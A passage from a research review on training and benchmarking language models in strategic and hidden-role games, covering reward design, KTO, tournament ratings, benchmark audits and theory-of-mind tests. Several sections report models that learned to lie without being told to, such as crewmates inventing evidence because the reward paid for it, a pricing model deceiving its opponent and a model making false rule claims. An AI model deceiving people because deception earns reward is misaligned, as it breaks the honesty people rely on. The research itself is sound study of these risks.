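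Crewmates that were all trained together sometimes learned a useless convention of staying silent during discussions and voting out the only player who spoke. This won almost every game against an imposter that hadn't learned the convention. Sarkar and colleagues prevented this by keeping one crewmate fixed during training, so the others couldn't rely on it to follow the convention.

*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* provides more evidence that winning or losing is a poor reward for training. With that reward alone, success at Werewolf rose to 88% during training and then fell to 38%. The clearest exception was the Assassin in Avalon, a game in which a secret minority sabotages missions. The Assassin can win by correctly naming one hidden player at the end, so the result depends mainly on a single inference.

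Its alternative reward measures how accurately players guess hidden roles and how closely other players' later actions follow the speaker's stated aim. It also adds points for useful events, such as removing a werewolf, and subtracts points for invalid answers and leaked secrets. The two main parts work better together. Without any training, prompting Qwen3-4B to plan how to influence others cut its win rate as villagers from 21% to 12%. A persuasive player with the wrong suspect can get an innocent player removed. Prompting the model to infer roles as well raised its win rate to 34%.

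Training with this reward raised the villagers' win rate in nine-player Werewolf from about 10% to at least 95%. Against werewolves played by nine other models, the trained villagers won between 72% and 96% of games. But the trained model controlled every villager and none was held fixed during training, so the team may have learned signals that outsiders couldn't imitate, as Sarkar and colleagues' crewmates did.

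A separate experiment in Avalon isolated the effect of one message from the trained model. The other players voted on a proposed team, read the message and voted again. During training, the final vote became 11% to 21% more likely to go in the model's favor, depending on the model.

### Multi-agent KTO: labelling each decision

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (*Multi-agent KTO*, 2025) trained a 72-billion-parameter model to play Werewolf by judging its decisions one at a time. The model first learned to imitate experienced players from 331 games, for which the players had also written down their reasons. It then played with and against a mixture of models, including GPT-4o, and the training program marked about 20,000 of the resulting decisions as desirable or unacceptable.

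The marks came from three sources. Fixed rules set the marks for votes and night-time actions, so poisoning a werewolf counted as desirable and poisoning a villager as undesirable. Marks for speeches depended on the vote, because a player who was voted out had probably spoken badly. GPT-4o also checked speeches for contradictions and for errors about what had happened in the game.

DPO needs two responses to the same situation, but a conversation among nine players rarely reaches the same point twice. KTO, or Kahneman-Tversky optimization, needs only one response and a label. It measures how much more likely a response has become than in the reference model, and compares this with the average drift $z_0$:

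$$r = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}, \qquad v = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma(\beta(r - z_0)) & \text{if desirable}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta(z_0 - r)) & \text{if unacceptable}\end{cases}$$

Training increases $v$, which makes desirable responses more likely and unacceptable ones less likely. The curve $\sigma$ flattens at both ends, so once a response's probability has changed a lot, training changes it little further. Ye and colleagues set $\lambda_D$ to 0.7 and $\lambda_U$ to 1, which partly offsets the larger number of desirable examples.

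| Opponent | Imitation only | Imitation and KTO |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 65% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56% | 62% |
| Separate strategy and language models | 55% | 53% |

The finished model also won 58% of its games against the imitation-only version and 12 of 20 against experienced human players. Since each matchup with another model had about 100 games, differences of five or six percentage points could be due to chance.

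Tests on a smaller, 14-billion-parameter model suggest that the labels and the mix of opponents both mattered. When Ye and colleagues labelled every decision by whether the player's side won, the average win rate was 45.8%, below the 49.6% for imitation alone. Labelling each decision separately raised the average to 54.5%. A version trained only against itself won 44% of games against GPT-4o, compared with 63% for the version trained against varied opponents.

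### Lies the rules require and lies that training finds

A werewolf or an imposter has to deceive the other players, because admitting its role loses the game. Ye and colleagues' training data includes a werewolf who poses as the Seer, accuses an innocent player and then votes against that player to make the accusation convincing. Everyone knows that some players are lying. Ye and colleagues compare this deception to bluffing in poker and call it fundamentally different from deception in the real world. Their position depends on the model not carrying the habit of deceiving outside the game.

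Sarkar and colleagues' crewmates invented evidence against the player they suspected, even though their task was to find the truth together and they had no need to lie. They did this because the speaking reward measures whether listeners become surer of the real imposter, so a made-up sighting of that player earns as much as a genuine one. Sarkar and colleagues consider this behaviour potentially dangerous outside the game.

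The pricing model in GameTalk also learned to lie without any instruction to do so. It was prompted to earn as much as possible and could talk before setting a price. It could have coordinated honestly, but deceiving this particular opponent earned more. Similarly, Qwen learned to make false claims about the rules in Trust-and-Split, though nothing in the game called for them.

*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* warns that rewarding persuasion can make a model more influential without making its statements truer, but the reward it uses doesn't penalize false statements. In its vote-steering experiment, the model played a werewolf's ally and earned points for getting other players to vote for someone who wasn't a werewolf. The werewolves' win rate rose by 48% with one model and by 4% to 17% with four others.

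Ye and colleagues check speeches against the record of the game. This could catch a crewmate's invented sighting, but not a werewolf who claims to be a villager and whose story fits all public events.

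## Tournaments and game suites: what strategic benchmarks show

Researchers who train a strategic model usually also choose its test opponents, and that choice can determine the result. In Leduc Hold'em, for example, GPT-4.1-mini won more than ToolPoker did against two weak programs but lost more against a solver. Competitions and shared game suites reduce this problem because models from many developers play each other under the same rules.

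GTBench and GameBench, both from 2024, were early suites that tested language models once on a range of games. In *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026), Plomecka, Yan and colleagues argue that one-time tests become outdated as models and prompts change. They therefore keep adding models and matches to Game Arena, a suite run by Google DeepMind and the competition site Kaggle.

### Payoffs and ratings

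The simplest score is a model's average payoff against fixed opponents. If the opponents never change, researchers can compare models tested years apart. But the score is weak evidence of how a model would play against other opponents. In some games, a careless player also earns more than a careful one, as the coin-flipper in *CHBench* does.

Ratings instead combine the results of many head-to-head matches. On the Elo scale, which chess players use, the chance that player $i$ beats player $j$ depends only on the difference between their ratings:

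$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_i - R_j)/400}}$$

A rating lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time, and a lead of 400 points means winning 91%. Game Arena fits all the ratings at once by choosing the values that make the recorded results most probable. It counts a draw as half a win.

Another system, TrueSkill, keeps two numbers for each player: an estimate of skill, $\mu$, and the uncertainty of that estimate, $\sigma$. A new player starts with $\mu = 25$ and $\sigma = 8.33$. After a two-player game without draws, the estimates change as follows:

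$$\mu_{\text{winner}} \leftarrow \mu_{\text{winner}} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{winner}}^2}{c}\,v, \qquad \mu_{\text{loser}} \leftarrow \mu_{\text{loser}} - \frac{\sigma_{\text{loser}}^2}{c}\,v$$

$$c^2 = 2\beta^2 + \sigma_{\text{winner}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{loser}}^2$$

Here $\beta$, usually 4.17, accounts for how much a player's performance varies from game to game. The factor $v$ is larger when the result is more surprising.

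When two new players meet, $c$ is 13.18 and $v$ is 0.80. The winner rises by 4.2 points to 29.2, the loser falls to 20.8, and both players' uncertainty drops to 7.2. If a new player instead beats an established one with $\mu = 30$ and $\sigma = 2$, the surprise raises $v$ to 1.13, so the newcomer gains 7.5 points. The established player loses only 0.4 because its rating is already based on many games.

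Both systems use only the result of a match. A new player whose opponent makes an illegal move on the first turn gains the same 4.2 points as one who wins a long, difficult game. A single number also can't represent cycles. If one player always chooses rock, another always paper and a third always scissors, and they meet equally often, all three get the same rating. The formula then predicts even matches, although the same player wins every time in each pairing. Ratings also depend on the other players, so 400 points in one suite may not be equivalent to 400 in another.

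### Distance from equilibrium and levels of reasoning

Exploitability is attractive for comparing models because it doesn't depend on who else enters a tournament. But researchers usually have to estimate how often a model chooses each action by asking it repeatedly, and small samples can make a perfect player look exploitable. In 30 rounds of matching pennies, a player who chooses heads and tails with equal probability will show a split of 60–40 or more uneven about 36% of the time. If researchers treated a 60–40 split as the player's true strategy, they would calculate an exploitability of 0.2 instead of zero.

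In *CHBench*, Liu and colleagues use a model's choices in games to estimate how deeply it reasons. Six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, played 15 small games for 30 rounds each, in all pairings, and made 14,400 choices. The researchers treat each model as a mixture of level-*k* players, from level 0, which chooses at random, to level 3. Players above level 0 occasionally make errors. The researchers find the mixture and error rates that make the recorded choices most probable, then use the average level as the model's score.

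Different mixtures of levels can fit the same choices. Suppose action A is the best response to a random opponent, B is the best response to A, and players above level 0 make errors 10% of the time. Level 0 then plays A in 50% of rounds, level 1 in 90% and level 2 in 10%. A model that plays A in 70% of rounds could be half level 0 and half level 1, with an average level of 0.5, or three quarters level 1 and one quarter level 2, with an average of 1.25. Only games in which the levels lead to different patterns of play can distinguish these mixtures.

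The assumptions also affect the ranking. Llama-3.1-70B had the highest average level, 1.13, just ahead of GPT-4o at 1.10. When Liu and colleagues assumed that players at each level respond to a mix of players from all lower levels, not just the one below, Llama fell to 0.75 and GPT-4o led with 1.25. All six models are now far out of date, but the same ambiguity would affect new ones.

In the basic version of the test, the prompt contained only the rules and the round number, so the model had no information about its opponent to adapt to. Liu and colleagues nonetheless consider the method robust because a model's level hardly changed from one opponent to another. Adding the history of play raised every model's average level. Letting each model discuss the game with a copy of itself acting as adviser lowered the level for five of the six models.

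Liu and colleagues conclude that chat harms strategic reasoning and suggest that advisers may have made the players more cooperative. In the prisoner's dilemma, players at every level above 0 defect. The method can therefore only explain cooperation as random choice or error, even if two players have good reason to cooperate over 30 rounds.

### The MindGames competition

In *MINDGAMES*, Wang, Thöni and colleagues (2026) describe a competition they organised for the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. Seventy-six teams submitted 944 agents, which played 29,571 games on TextArena, a platform for text-based games. An agent could be a language model alone or one combined with memory, code and other tools. Teams first tested their agents in 25,307 games on an open ladder. The organisers then froze the entries, reset the ratings and ran a final stage of 4,264 games.

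| Game | Players | Main demand | Total games | Final-stage games with an invalid move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto | 2 | Predicting how an opponent will divide its troops | 9,319 | 8.5% |
| Prisoner's dilemma with messages | 3 | Deciding whom to trust | 7,556 | 0% |
| Codenames | 4 | Giving clues that a teammate will understand | 6,482 | 38.6% |
| Secret Mafia | 6 | Deceiving others or detecting deception | 6,214 | 50.3% |

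In Codenames, one member of each team knows which of the 25 words on the board belong to the team. That player gives a one-word clue and a number, and the teammate guesses the words. Secret Mafia resembles Werewolf, with two mafia members against a doctor, a detective and two villagers.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the program replaced any invalid answer with "cooperate" and continued the game, so the zero recorded there doesn't show that every agent gave valid answers. The scoring also changed the incentives. The player with the highest total received 1 and the others −1, with ties allowed at the top, so an agent's result depended on how its total compared with the others' rather than on how high it was. Results from this version are therefore weak evidence of whether an agent would cooperate when its own payoff is what matters.

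#### What the leading agents had in common

One division admitted only open-weight models with fewer than nine billion parameters, and the other allowed any model. The table gives the final TrueSkill scores of the top three teams in each.

| Games | Small open models | Any model |
|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto, prisoner's dilemma and Codenames | In2AI 34.2, STARS 26.8, RLGaming 25.8 | In2AI 38.0, RLGaming 37.1, Odyssean 34.2 |
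| Secret Mafia | RLGaming 27.2, Tungsten 23.8, Odyssean 18.4 | Phoebus 13.9, CerebrAI 7.8, RLGaming 3.2 |

The higher scores for small models in Secret Mafia don't mean that they were better, because the two divisions had different pools of opponents.

Eight of the twelve leading entries controlled the form of the model's output, for example by checking that moves were legal or keeping private reasoning out of public messages. In the small-model division, four of the six leaders fine-tuned their models on records of games. In the unrestricted division, five of the six did no special training and relied on stronger models, prompts and supporting software.

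The exception was In2AI, which entered the same trained Qwen3-8B in both divisions and won both, finishing ahead of a prompted GPT-5 in the unrestricted one. It led second place there by only 0.9 points. The leading small models' Secret Mafia scores had an uncertainty of almost 3 points, so if the uncertainty here was similar, the order of the top two could be due to chance. In2AI had also trained on the competition's games, so the result shows that a small model with the right practice could match a much larger general model from 2025 at those games, but not that it would do so at unfamiliar ones.

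In training, In2AI based the Colonel Blotto reward on the share of rounds won, so a narrow defeat earned a higher reward than a heavy one. It left out moves that had no outcome to learn from, such as a legal clue that the teammate answered with an unreadable guess, but penalised invalid moves. Since no two moves had the same history, In2AI compared each move with others from the same type of game, instead of grouping responses to one prompt as GRPO does.

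Several teams found that extra components could make an untrained model worse. One team added a layer for memory and deduction to its Secret Mafia agent, and the win rate fell from 25% to 16.7%. After the team trained the model on a stronger model's games, the same design won 45% of the time. Another team trained on only the 20% of its games that a language-model judge gave the top grade, and got a stronger agent than when it used the full set. The teams reported these results themselves and used separate systems, so the results are weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

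Training on a narrow range of opponents also led RLGaming's fine-tuned agents to learn particular troop divisions in Colonel Blotto and to always defect in the prisoner's dilemma. The team responded by training on games from a mixture of rule-based programs, trained agents and commercial models.

#### Surviving other players' mistakes

In Secret Mafia, an agent that made an invalid move could try again, but a second invalid move in a row eliminated it and could end the game. The leading small models made few invalid moves but constantly played with agents that did make them.

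| Agent | Games | Games in which it made an error | Games in which another player did | Games that another player's fatal error ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLGaming | 130 | 4 | 129 | 61 |
| Tungsten | 132 | 10 | 131 | 63 |
| Odyssean | 106 | 0 | 105 | 46 |

Games that ended early lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with the usual 8 to 12, so agents had little time to deceive or be found out. An agent could therefore rise in the ranking by making legal moves while others failed to, which Wang and colleagues call an error-survival confound. Removing every game with an error wouldn't make the ranking reliable, because it would leave each of these three agents with a single game.

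Codenames had a milder version of the problem. An illegal clue ended the game, and In2AI's opponents lost 34 of its 69 games this way. In2AI gave only four illegal clues, while second-placed STARS gave 17. The rankings in Colonel Blotto are easier to interpret because the three leaders made no fatal errors in 446 games and their opponents made only six.

Wang and colleagues propose a warning rule for other competitions. If more than about 30% of games contain an error, and the typical failed game ends before half its expected length, a high rank mainly reflects an ability to survive other players' failures. They drew these thresholds from the same four games, so how well the rule works elsewhere is still unknown. It would also miss a game like this prisoner's dilemma, where the program corrects invalid moves without counting them as errors.

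A Secret Mafia tournament would need separate scores for each role even if no agent made invalid moves. Agents generally won more often as mafia than in the other roles, so an agent that drew the mafia role more often would have an advantage. One team already won about 90% of its games as mafia but 16% as villagers, until its changes raised the villager win rate to 60%.

### An audit that corrected its own first release

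Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, found a more serious problem with missing answers in their own benchmark. Seven models had played 1,855 games, including a bluffing game, a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a sealed-bid auction. Pechon-Elkins and Chun published the results, then compared them with the models' original answers and withdrew several of the main findings.

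Each response had a limit of 1,024 tokens, including any hidden reasoning. Kimi K2, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot, often reached the limit before giving a move. The program then entered a default move, and the records didn't distinguish it from one the model had chosen.

| Game | Default move | Share of Kimi K2's moves |
|---|---|---|
| Bluffing game | Claim 1, which is never a bluff | 99.5% |
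| Prisoner's dilemma | Defect | 78% |
| Auction | The equilibrium bid | 88.8% |

Most of the defections recorded for Kimi K2 in the prisoner's dilemma were failures to answer, though the first release credited the model with "strategic defection timing". These failures earned it high scores against six cooperative opponents, and failing to answer in the auction made it look like an almost perfect bidder. Wins over models that weren't answering also raised other models' ratings in the bluffing game by 43 to 176 points.

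#### The wrong equilibrium

In the bluffing game, each player gets a secret number from 1 to 6 and claims to have that number or a higher one. The higher claim earns 3 points. Catching a bluff earns the challenger 4 points, and challenging an honest claim costs 2. If the probability that a claim is a bluff is $p$, a challenge earns zero on average when

$$4p - 2(1-p) = 0$$

which gives $p = 1/3$. In the equilibrium that Pechon-Elkins and Chun computed, players always bluff with a 1 or 2 and are honest with higher numbers. A player with a 1 claims 5 half the time and 6 the other half. For every two honest claims of 6 there is therefore one bluff, so one claim in three is false, as the formula requires.

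Players in this equilibrium bluff with one third of all numbers but two thirds of the low numbers, 1 to 3. The first release measured bluffing only among low numbers and compared it with a target of 0.340, which came from payoffs that the program didn't use. By the last two rounds, the recorded rate was 0.344, and the first release reported that the models had converged on equilibrium. Much of the match came from default claims, which are never bluffs and so lowered the average. Among real answers, the rate was 0.52, well above the old target but below the correct target of 2/3. Even 2/3 may not be the only reasonable target, because Pechon-Elkins and Chun don't claim that their equilibrium is the only one.

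They also tested formulas that assume players tend to choose moves with higher payoffs but don't always choose the best one. A fixed bluffing rate for each model predicted choices outside the fitted data at least as well as these formulas or the equilibrium did. This is a reason for caution about methods such as CHBench, because a formula based on strategic reasoning can fit a model that is only following a habit.

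#### A finding from missing data

To test whether wording affected play, Pechon-Elkins and Chun also described the bluffing game in a formal style and in a minimal one. Their first release gave a bluffing rate of exactly zero for both new versions in both models tested, but only because the records of these games lacked a field that the analysis program needed. The program found no data and output zero, which they took as evidence that the change of wording had eliminated bluffing.

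According to rates recalculated from the recorded moves, Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed with about 59% of low numbers under all three descriptions. GPT-4o-mini bluffed with 8% under the original description and 65% to 67% under the new ones. Wording mattered for GPT-4o-mini, but in the opposite direction from the published result. The reason is unclear because the new prompts dropped the word "bluff" and also displayed the range of legal claims more prominently. Each condition had only ten games.

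Another withdrawn result was a correlation of −0.95 between skill at the bluffing game and skill at predicting a partner's confidence. Only four models had enough valid answers in both games, too few for any correlation to be significant under the researchers' test.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun have published the transcripts and marked which moves are valid, so others can check how many answers were missing. They haven't yet released the code for the corrected analysis and the equilibrium.

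#### Practical checks

The audit and the MindGames results suggest several checks for anyone who runs or reads a strategic benchmark:

- Keep the original answers and mark every move that the program supplied or changed. Report results with and without those moves.
- Give the share of empty and cut-off answers for each model, since a token limit affects models that reason at length more than others.
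- Record missing data as missing, and look at the transcripts when a rate is exactly zero.
- Solve the game that the code actually runs, and make sure that the target and the measured rate cover the same cases.
- Recalculate the ratings without games in which an opponent failed to answer or made a fatal error.
- Repeat the test with different descriptions of the same rules.

### Frontier models in late 2026

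Plomecka and colleagues report 147,015 Game Arena matches between 39 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The data cover ten games and run to 11 November 2026, except for the poker data, which stop on 8 October and don't include the Gemini 4 models, Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.1. The table shows Elo ratings for some of the models. In chess and poker, the lowest-rated model has a rating of zero.

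| Model | All games | Chess | Two-player poker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 424 | 1,648 | not rated |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 361 | 1,372 | not rated |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 356 | 1,315 | not rated |
| GPT-6 Astra | 313 | 1,437 | 439 |
| GPT-5.5 | 284 | 1,245 | 412 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 232 | 763 | 379 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 222 | 1,134 | 417 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 201 | 1,343 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 147 | 50 | 352 |

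Gemini 4 Carbon leads overall, and the formula predicts that it would win 59% of its games against second-placed Gemini 4 Argon. The overall rating gives each game equal weight, and five of the ten are board games without hidden information, such as chess and checkers. A model can therefore rank highly without being especially good at bluffing or reading an opponent. Gemini 3.5 Flash is sixth in chess and last of 28 in poker. Claude Opus 4.6 is second from last in chess but twelfth in poker, ahead of its successors Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

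The overall rating also hides extreme failures. In one game, Gemini 4 Carbon ranked last of 39 models, although it averaged 46,000 tokens per turn, far more than any other model. Its rating doesn't show whether it chose poor moves or failed to complete them.

GPT-6 Astra leads in poker, but its margin of error overlaps with those of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Its 22-point rating lead over GPT-5.6 Sol corresponds to winning about 53% of their matches. Each match has 100 hands, and the rating depends only on which model wins the match, not on how many chips it wins. A model that wins many matches narrowly and loses a few heavily could therefore rank above one that wins more chips overall. The ratings also compare the models only with each other, so they don't show how close GPT-6 Astra comes to a solver's play.

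Game Arena's matches cost $1.44 million in model fees, nearly three quarters of it for poker. In *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, published at the launch, Google promised more than a hundred matches between every pair of models. The current system schedules fewer matches for a pair once there is enough evidence of which model is better. This reduced the total by about 62% compared with a fixed number for each pair. Plomecka and colleagues tested this approach on a complete chess tournament between 18 models and got almost the same ranking from 24% of the games.

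Standings change quickly. Game Arena added Werewolf and poker in February 2026, and The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top places in every ranking. By October, Gemini 3 Flash was 22nd of 28 in poker. Vals AI's *Poker Agent* tests a different form of poker, with 17 models playing 20,000 hands at tables of ten. At a table that size, a model may gain more from exploiting weak opponents than it would in a two-player match against a strong one.

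Game Arena's November rankings don't include Werewolf or Diplomacy. The Decoder reported that GPT-5 came first in an earlier Werewolf test by the French startup Foaster.ai, winning 96.7% of its games. The most recent results for a hidden-role game come from *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, November 2026), for which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel ran 386 games of Blood on the Clocktower. In this game, a secret evil team tries to kill the good players before they can identify and execute its leader, the Demon. Copies of one model made up the whole good team, and copies of another made up the evil team.

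GPT-6 Astra did best, with a rating about 430 points above that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was released seven months earlier. That gap corresponds to winning 92% of their games. In one game against Claude Opus 5.5, Astra played the Demon and pretended to be an Investigator, a good role that receives information about who is evil. An evil teammate, whose power would still work after its death, privately suggested that the Demon accuse it. The good team executed the teammate, and a good player later confirmed that it had been evil. The Demon became the most trusted player, and the evil team won.

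Patel takes the ratings as evidence that models have become much better at coordinating and planning over a long game. But with 386 games split among all the pairings, each pairing played only a few, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. Each model also played alongside copies of itself, which may be easier to predict and trust than other partners. The crewmates in Sarkar and colleagues' study developed a private convention under similar conditions, so a model that coordinates well with its copies may do worse in a mixed team.

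## Whether a winning model has modelled its opponent

When GPT-6 Astra won at Blood on the Clocktower as the Demon, its victory seemed to depend on what the good players came to believe, but its rating records only that it won. Payoffs also don't show whether a model has estimated its opponent's beliefs, because a player can choose the right move without doing so.

Hide-and-seek with two hiding places is the same game as matching pennies. The seeker wins 1 by choosing the same place as the hider and loses 1 otherwise. A seeker can win by habit, by counting the hider's past choices or by inferring what the hider expects, and all three methods can earn the same payoff until something changes the hider's expectations.

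### Stories about false beliefs

Psychologists usually avoid the problem by asking directly what a character in a story believes. In one version, a bag labelled "chocolate" contains popcorn, and a character has read the label but not looked inside. In a study by Michal Kosinski, GPT-4 solved 75% of such false-belief tasks, about as many as six-year-old children. But in 2023 Tomer Ullman found that small changes to the stories made language models fail. If the bag is transparent, for example, the character can see the popcorn, but a model that has learned the usual story may still answer "chocolate".

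Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, argue that researchers disagree about such results partly because some are asking whether a model gives the same answers as people, and others whether it reaches them by the same kind of computation. Hu and colleagues compare this to the mirror test, in which an animal with a red dot on its forehead passes if it sees its reflection and touches its own head. An engineer could build a robot that passes without recognising itself, by programming it to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot.

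Failure on an altered story can also mislead, since a tricky story may test general reasoning as much as theory of mind. A model may pass a published one only because its developer has since trained it on that story.

Researchers can also look inside the model. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) traces how Qwen2.5-14B answers false-belief questions. One set of components in the middle of the network detects that a representation differs from the current state of the world, and a later set retrieves the answer. The same mechanism handles out-of-date photographs, so it isn't specific to minds. The model is doing more than recalling a memorised story, but it may treat a person's belief much as it treats an old photograph. The paper leaves open whether the model also does something specific to beliefs.

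### Opponents whose beliefs are known

In a story, the character doesn't respond to the model. *Beyond Successful Play*, by Hanbo Xie, Yue Zhao and Robert Wilson, instead has models play 50-round matches of hide-and-seek against programs that adapt to them. Three of the programs keep explicit beliefs and revise them after each round by Bayesian updating, the standard method for adjusting probabilities to new evidence:

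- ToM0 estimates how often the model chooses each place.
- ToM1 treats the model as a learner like ToM0 and estimates what it expects.
- ToM2 allows for the model being like either ToM0 or ToM1.

Before each round, the researchers can read two numbers from the program. One is its belief, meaning the probability it gives to the model choosing the first place. The other is the probability that the program will choose the first place itself. They can therefore check separate links in the chain from what a model has seen to what it earns:

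$$\text{history} \to \text{forecast} \to \text{best response} \to \text{action} \to \text{payoff}$$

A good payoff is weak evidence that a model has accurately forecast the probability of its opponent's actions. Suppose a hider chooses between two places and has a 55% chance of choosing the first. A seeker that forecasts 95% is wrong by 40 percentage points but still searches the better place. It would search the worse place if it forecast 49%, although that forecast is wrong by only 6 points.

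A model can also forecast its opponent's move and then fail to identify the best reply to it. In one test, an untrained Qwen2.5-7B wrote down the opponent's likely move, its own best reply and its final choice. Its stated best reply fitted its prediction in 96% of decisions when it played the hider but only 39% when it played the seeker, which means that as seeker it usually gave the reply a hider should make. In both roles, its final choice always matched its stated reply.

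### Better play without better beliefs

Xie, Zhao and Wilson trained Qwen2.5-7B on recorded games against six opponents: the three above, a biased random player, a simple reward learner and a "win-stay, lose-shift" player, which repeats a choice that won and changes one that lost. The first model learned to imitate the choice that would have won each recorded round. The second learned from the same games but also wrote out a prediction of the opponent's strategy and next move before choosing. The third was the second model trained further with GRPO, which rewarded correct predictions and choices that followed from them. The table gives average payoffs per match for the first and third models. The maximum is 50, and a player who flips a coin averages zero against any opponent.

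| Model | Opponent | As seeker | As hider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | ToM2 | −13.5 | −14.4 |
| Imitation | ToM2 | +2.3 | −1.2 |
| Imitation | GPT-5.4 | +1.9 | −14.7 |
| GRPO | Win-stay, lose-shift | +38.3 | +33.4 |
| GRPO | ToM2 | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| GRPO | GPT-5.4 | −8.6 | −17.5 |

A payoff of −13.5 means winning 36.5% of rounds, and +2.3 means winning 52.3%. The untrained model did worse than it would have by flipping a coin, because ToM2 could predict its choices. Each average comes from 20 matches, so a coin-flipper's average would have a standard error of about 1.6. The trained model's results against ToM2 are within the range that coin-flipping could produce, so most of the improvement could have come from becoming harder for ToM2 to predict. The model hadn't become unpredictable in general, though, because it lost heavily when it played as hider against GPT-5.4.

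A model can also score highly against the win-stay, lose-shift player without estimating beliefs, because that player's next move follows directly from the last result and a short rule can beat it. In one of the two roles, untrained Qwen2.5-72B won 49 of 50 rounds against it in every match. Against ToM2, the same model averaged −13.0 as seeker and −16.1 as hider, worse than the version with three billion weights.

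The researchers directly tested whether the second model could report the opponent's beliefs. This model had learned to write out the opponent's strategy, and its play against ToM2 had also improved. They scored its answers by mean squared error, the average squared difference between the reported probability and the true one. The model's error was 0.0161, while always answering 50% gave an error of 0.0105 (typical errors of about 13 and 10 percentage points). The constant guess was hard to beat because the opponents' beliefs stayed fairly close to 50%. The test was also small, with only six matches of ten rounds. But further training on the true beliefs reduced the model's error only to about 0.015, still worse than the constant guess.

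A model's play can improve while its predictions get worse. In a small GRPO experiment that rewarded accurate probabilities, the average payoff as seeker rose from −13.7 to −4.3 while the share of correct predictions fell from 70% to 60%. In a longer run, the model's written predictions, best replies and final choices agreed more than 99% of the time, but its reasoning started from forecasts that were less accurate than a constant 50%.

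### Forecasting with and without the opponent's type

Training can improve a model's forecasts of its opponent's actions. In a separate experiment, Xie, Zhao and Wilson trained Qwen2.5-7B on the opponent's true action probabilities. The prompt gave the history of play and the opponent's type and settings, but not the opponent's current belief. On 60 new matches, the forecast error fell from 0.081 to 0.010. A constant guess had an error of 0.059.

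The forecasts depended heavily on the extra information. In another set of matches, the error rose from 0.012 to 0.052 when the prompt gave only the history. The researchers then continued training two versions of the model with the same targets and number of updates. One version's training examples always included the opponent's details, while the other's included them half the time.

| Model | Error with details | Error without details |
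|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 0.012 | 0.052 |
| Details always supplied | 0.009 | 0.049 |
| Details supplied half the time | 0.009 | 0.034 |

Mixed training reduced the error without details by about 32% compared with the other version, but that error was still nearly four times the error with details. Mixed training improved forecasts for ToM1 and ToM2 but made them worse for ToM0. For ToM2, the opponent with the most complex beliefs, the advantage over a constant guess was small enough to be due to chance. The forecasts were all for recorded matches, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model would play better. The experiment also used only one training run for each version.

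### Using a belief and inferring one

A larger model had a similar weakness. GPT-5.4 could calculate an opponent's action probability to within 0.001 in 52 of 54 cases when given the exact rules by which the opponent updates its beliefs. Without those rules or the opponent's type, it had to infer the opponent's beliefs from play.

In one test, GPT-5.4 chose moves using either its own report of the opponent's belief or the true belief. It chose the best action in 36 of 54 decisions (66.7%) with its own report and in 52 (96.3%) with the true belief. The 54 decisions come from only six matches. The true belief also led to clearly better choices than a belief taken from a different match, so the gain came from the belief's content and not merely from having a number in the prompt.

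This is a limited kind of understanding. A hider that thinks the seeker will go left should go right, so a seeker that knows this belief needs only one step of reasoning to see that it should go right too. In ordinary play, the model has to work out the belief first.

Asking GPT-5.4 to report a belief before forecasting didn't reliably improve its forecasts. In 24 further matches, its forecast error was 0.064 without the report and 0.059 with it, a difference that could be chance. The reports were less accurate than a constant guess, with an error of 0.027 compared with 0.013. A separate predictor, trained on other matches against these opponents, reached a forecast error of 0.019 from the same observations, so a learner could extract useful information from the history. GPT-5.4 had no such training, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two reasons better.

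### Winning as an impostor without deceiving anyone

If a model doesn't need to understand beliefs to win at hide-and-seek, it might also not need to change them to win at a game of deception. Mirakhor (2026), in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, a Carnegie Mellon master's thesis, examined this in Among Us with 21 models and 8,718 games. Before and after each discussion, every surviving player gave the probability that each other player was an impostor. The measure of an impostor's deception is how far the crewmates' average suspicion of it fell:

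$$\Delta S = \text{average suspicion before} - \text{average suspicion after}$$

When copies of one model played all the roles, $\Delta S$ was negative for every model, ranging from −0.005 to −0.167, meaning that crewmates became more suspicious of the impostor after talking. Impostors still won about 7% of games with one impostor and 35% to 54% of games with two. They could win by killing crewmates quickly or surviving until time ran out. In games between different models, a model's rating as a crewmate correlated at 0.81 with how well it identified impostors. Its rating as an impostor correlated at only 0.22 with deception and 0.47 with a measure of kills and survival. Mirakhor concludes that models can win often without deception, much as they could rank highly in the MindGames competition without strategy.

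The ratings clearly fail to measure deception, but the evidence that the models didn't deceive is weaker. Impostors are guilty, so an honest exchange of evidence should raise suspicion of them. A good liar might only slow that rise, and $\Delta S$ would still be negative. A fair baseline would be the change in suspicion when the impostor says nothing. The game program also made lying harder by checking claims about location against its own records and marking false ones as lies in the listeners' prompts. It also gave the impostors alibis and a list of lies to choose from, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a model could invent a good story.

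*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski, 2026) found similar limits in 1,100 games of Among Us. Impostors mostly gave vague or evasive answers instead of outright lies. Such answers became more common under social pressure but rarely improved the impostors' chances of winning.

### Watching a game instead of playing it

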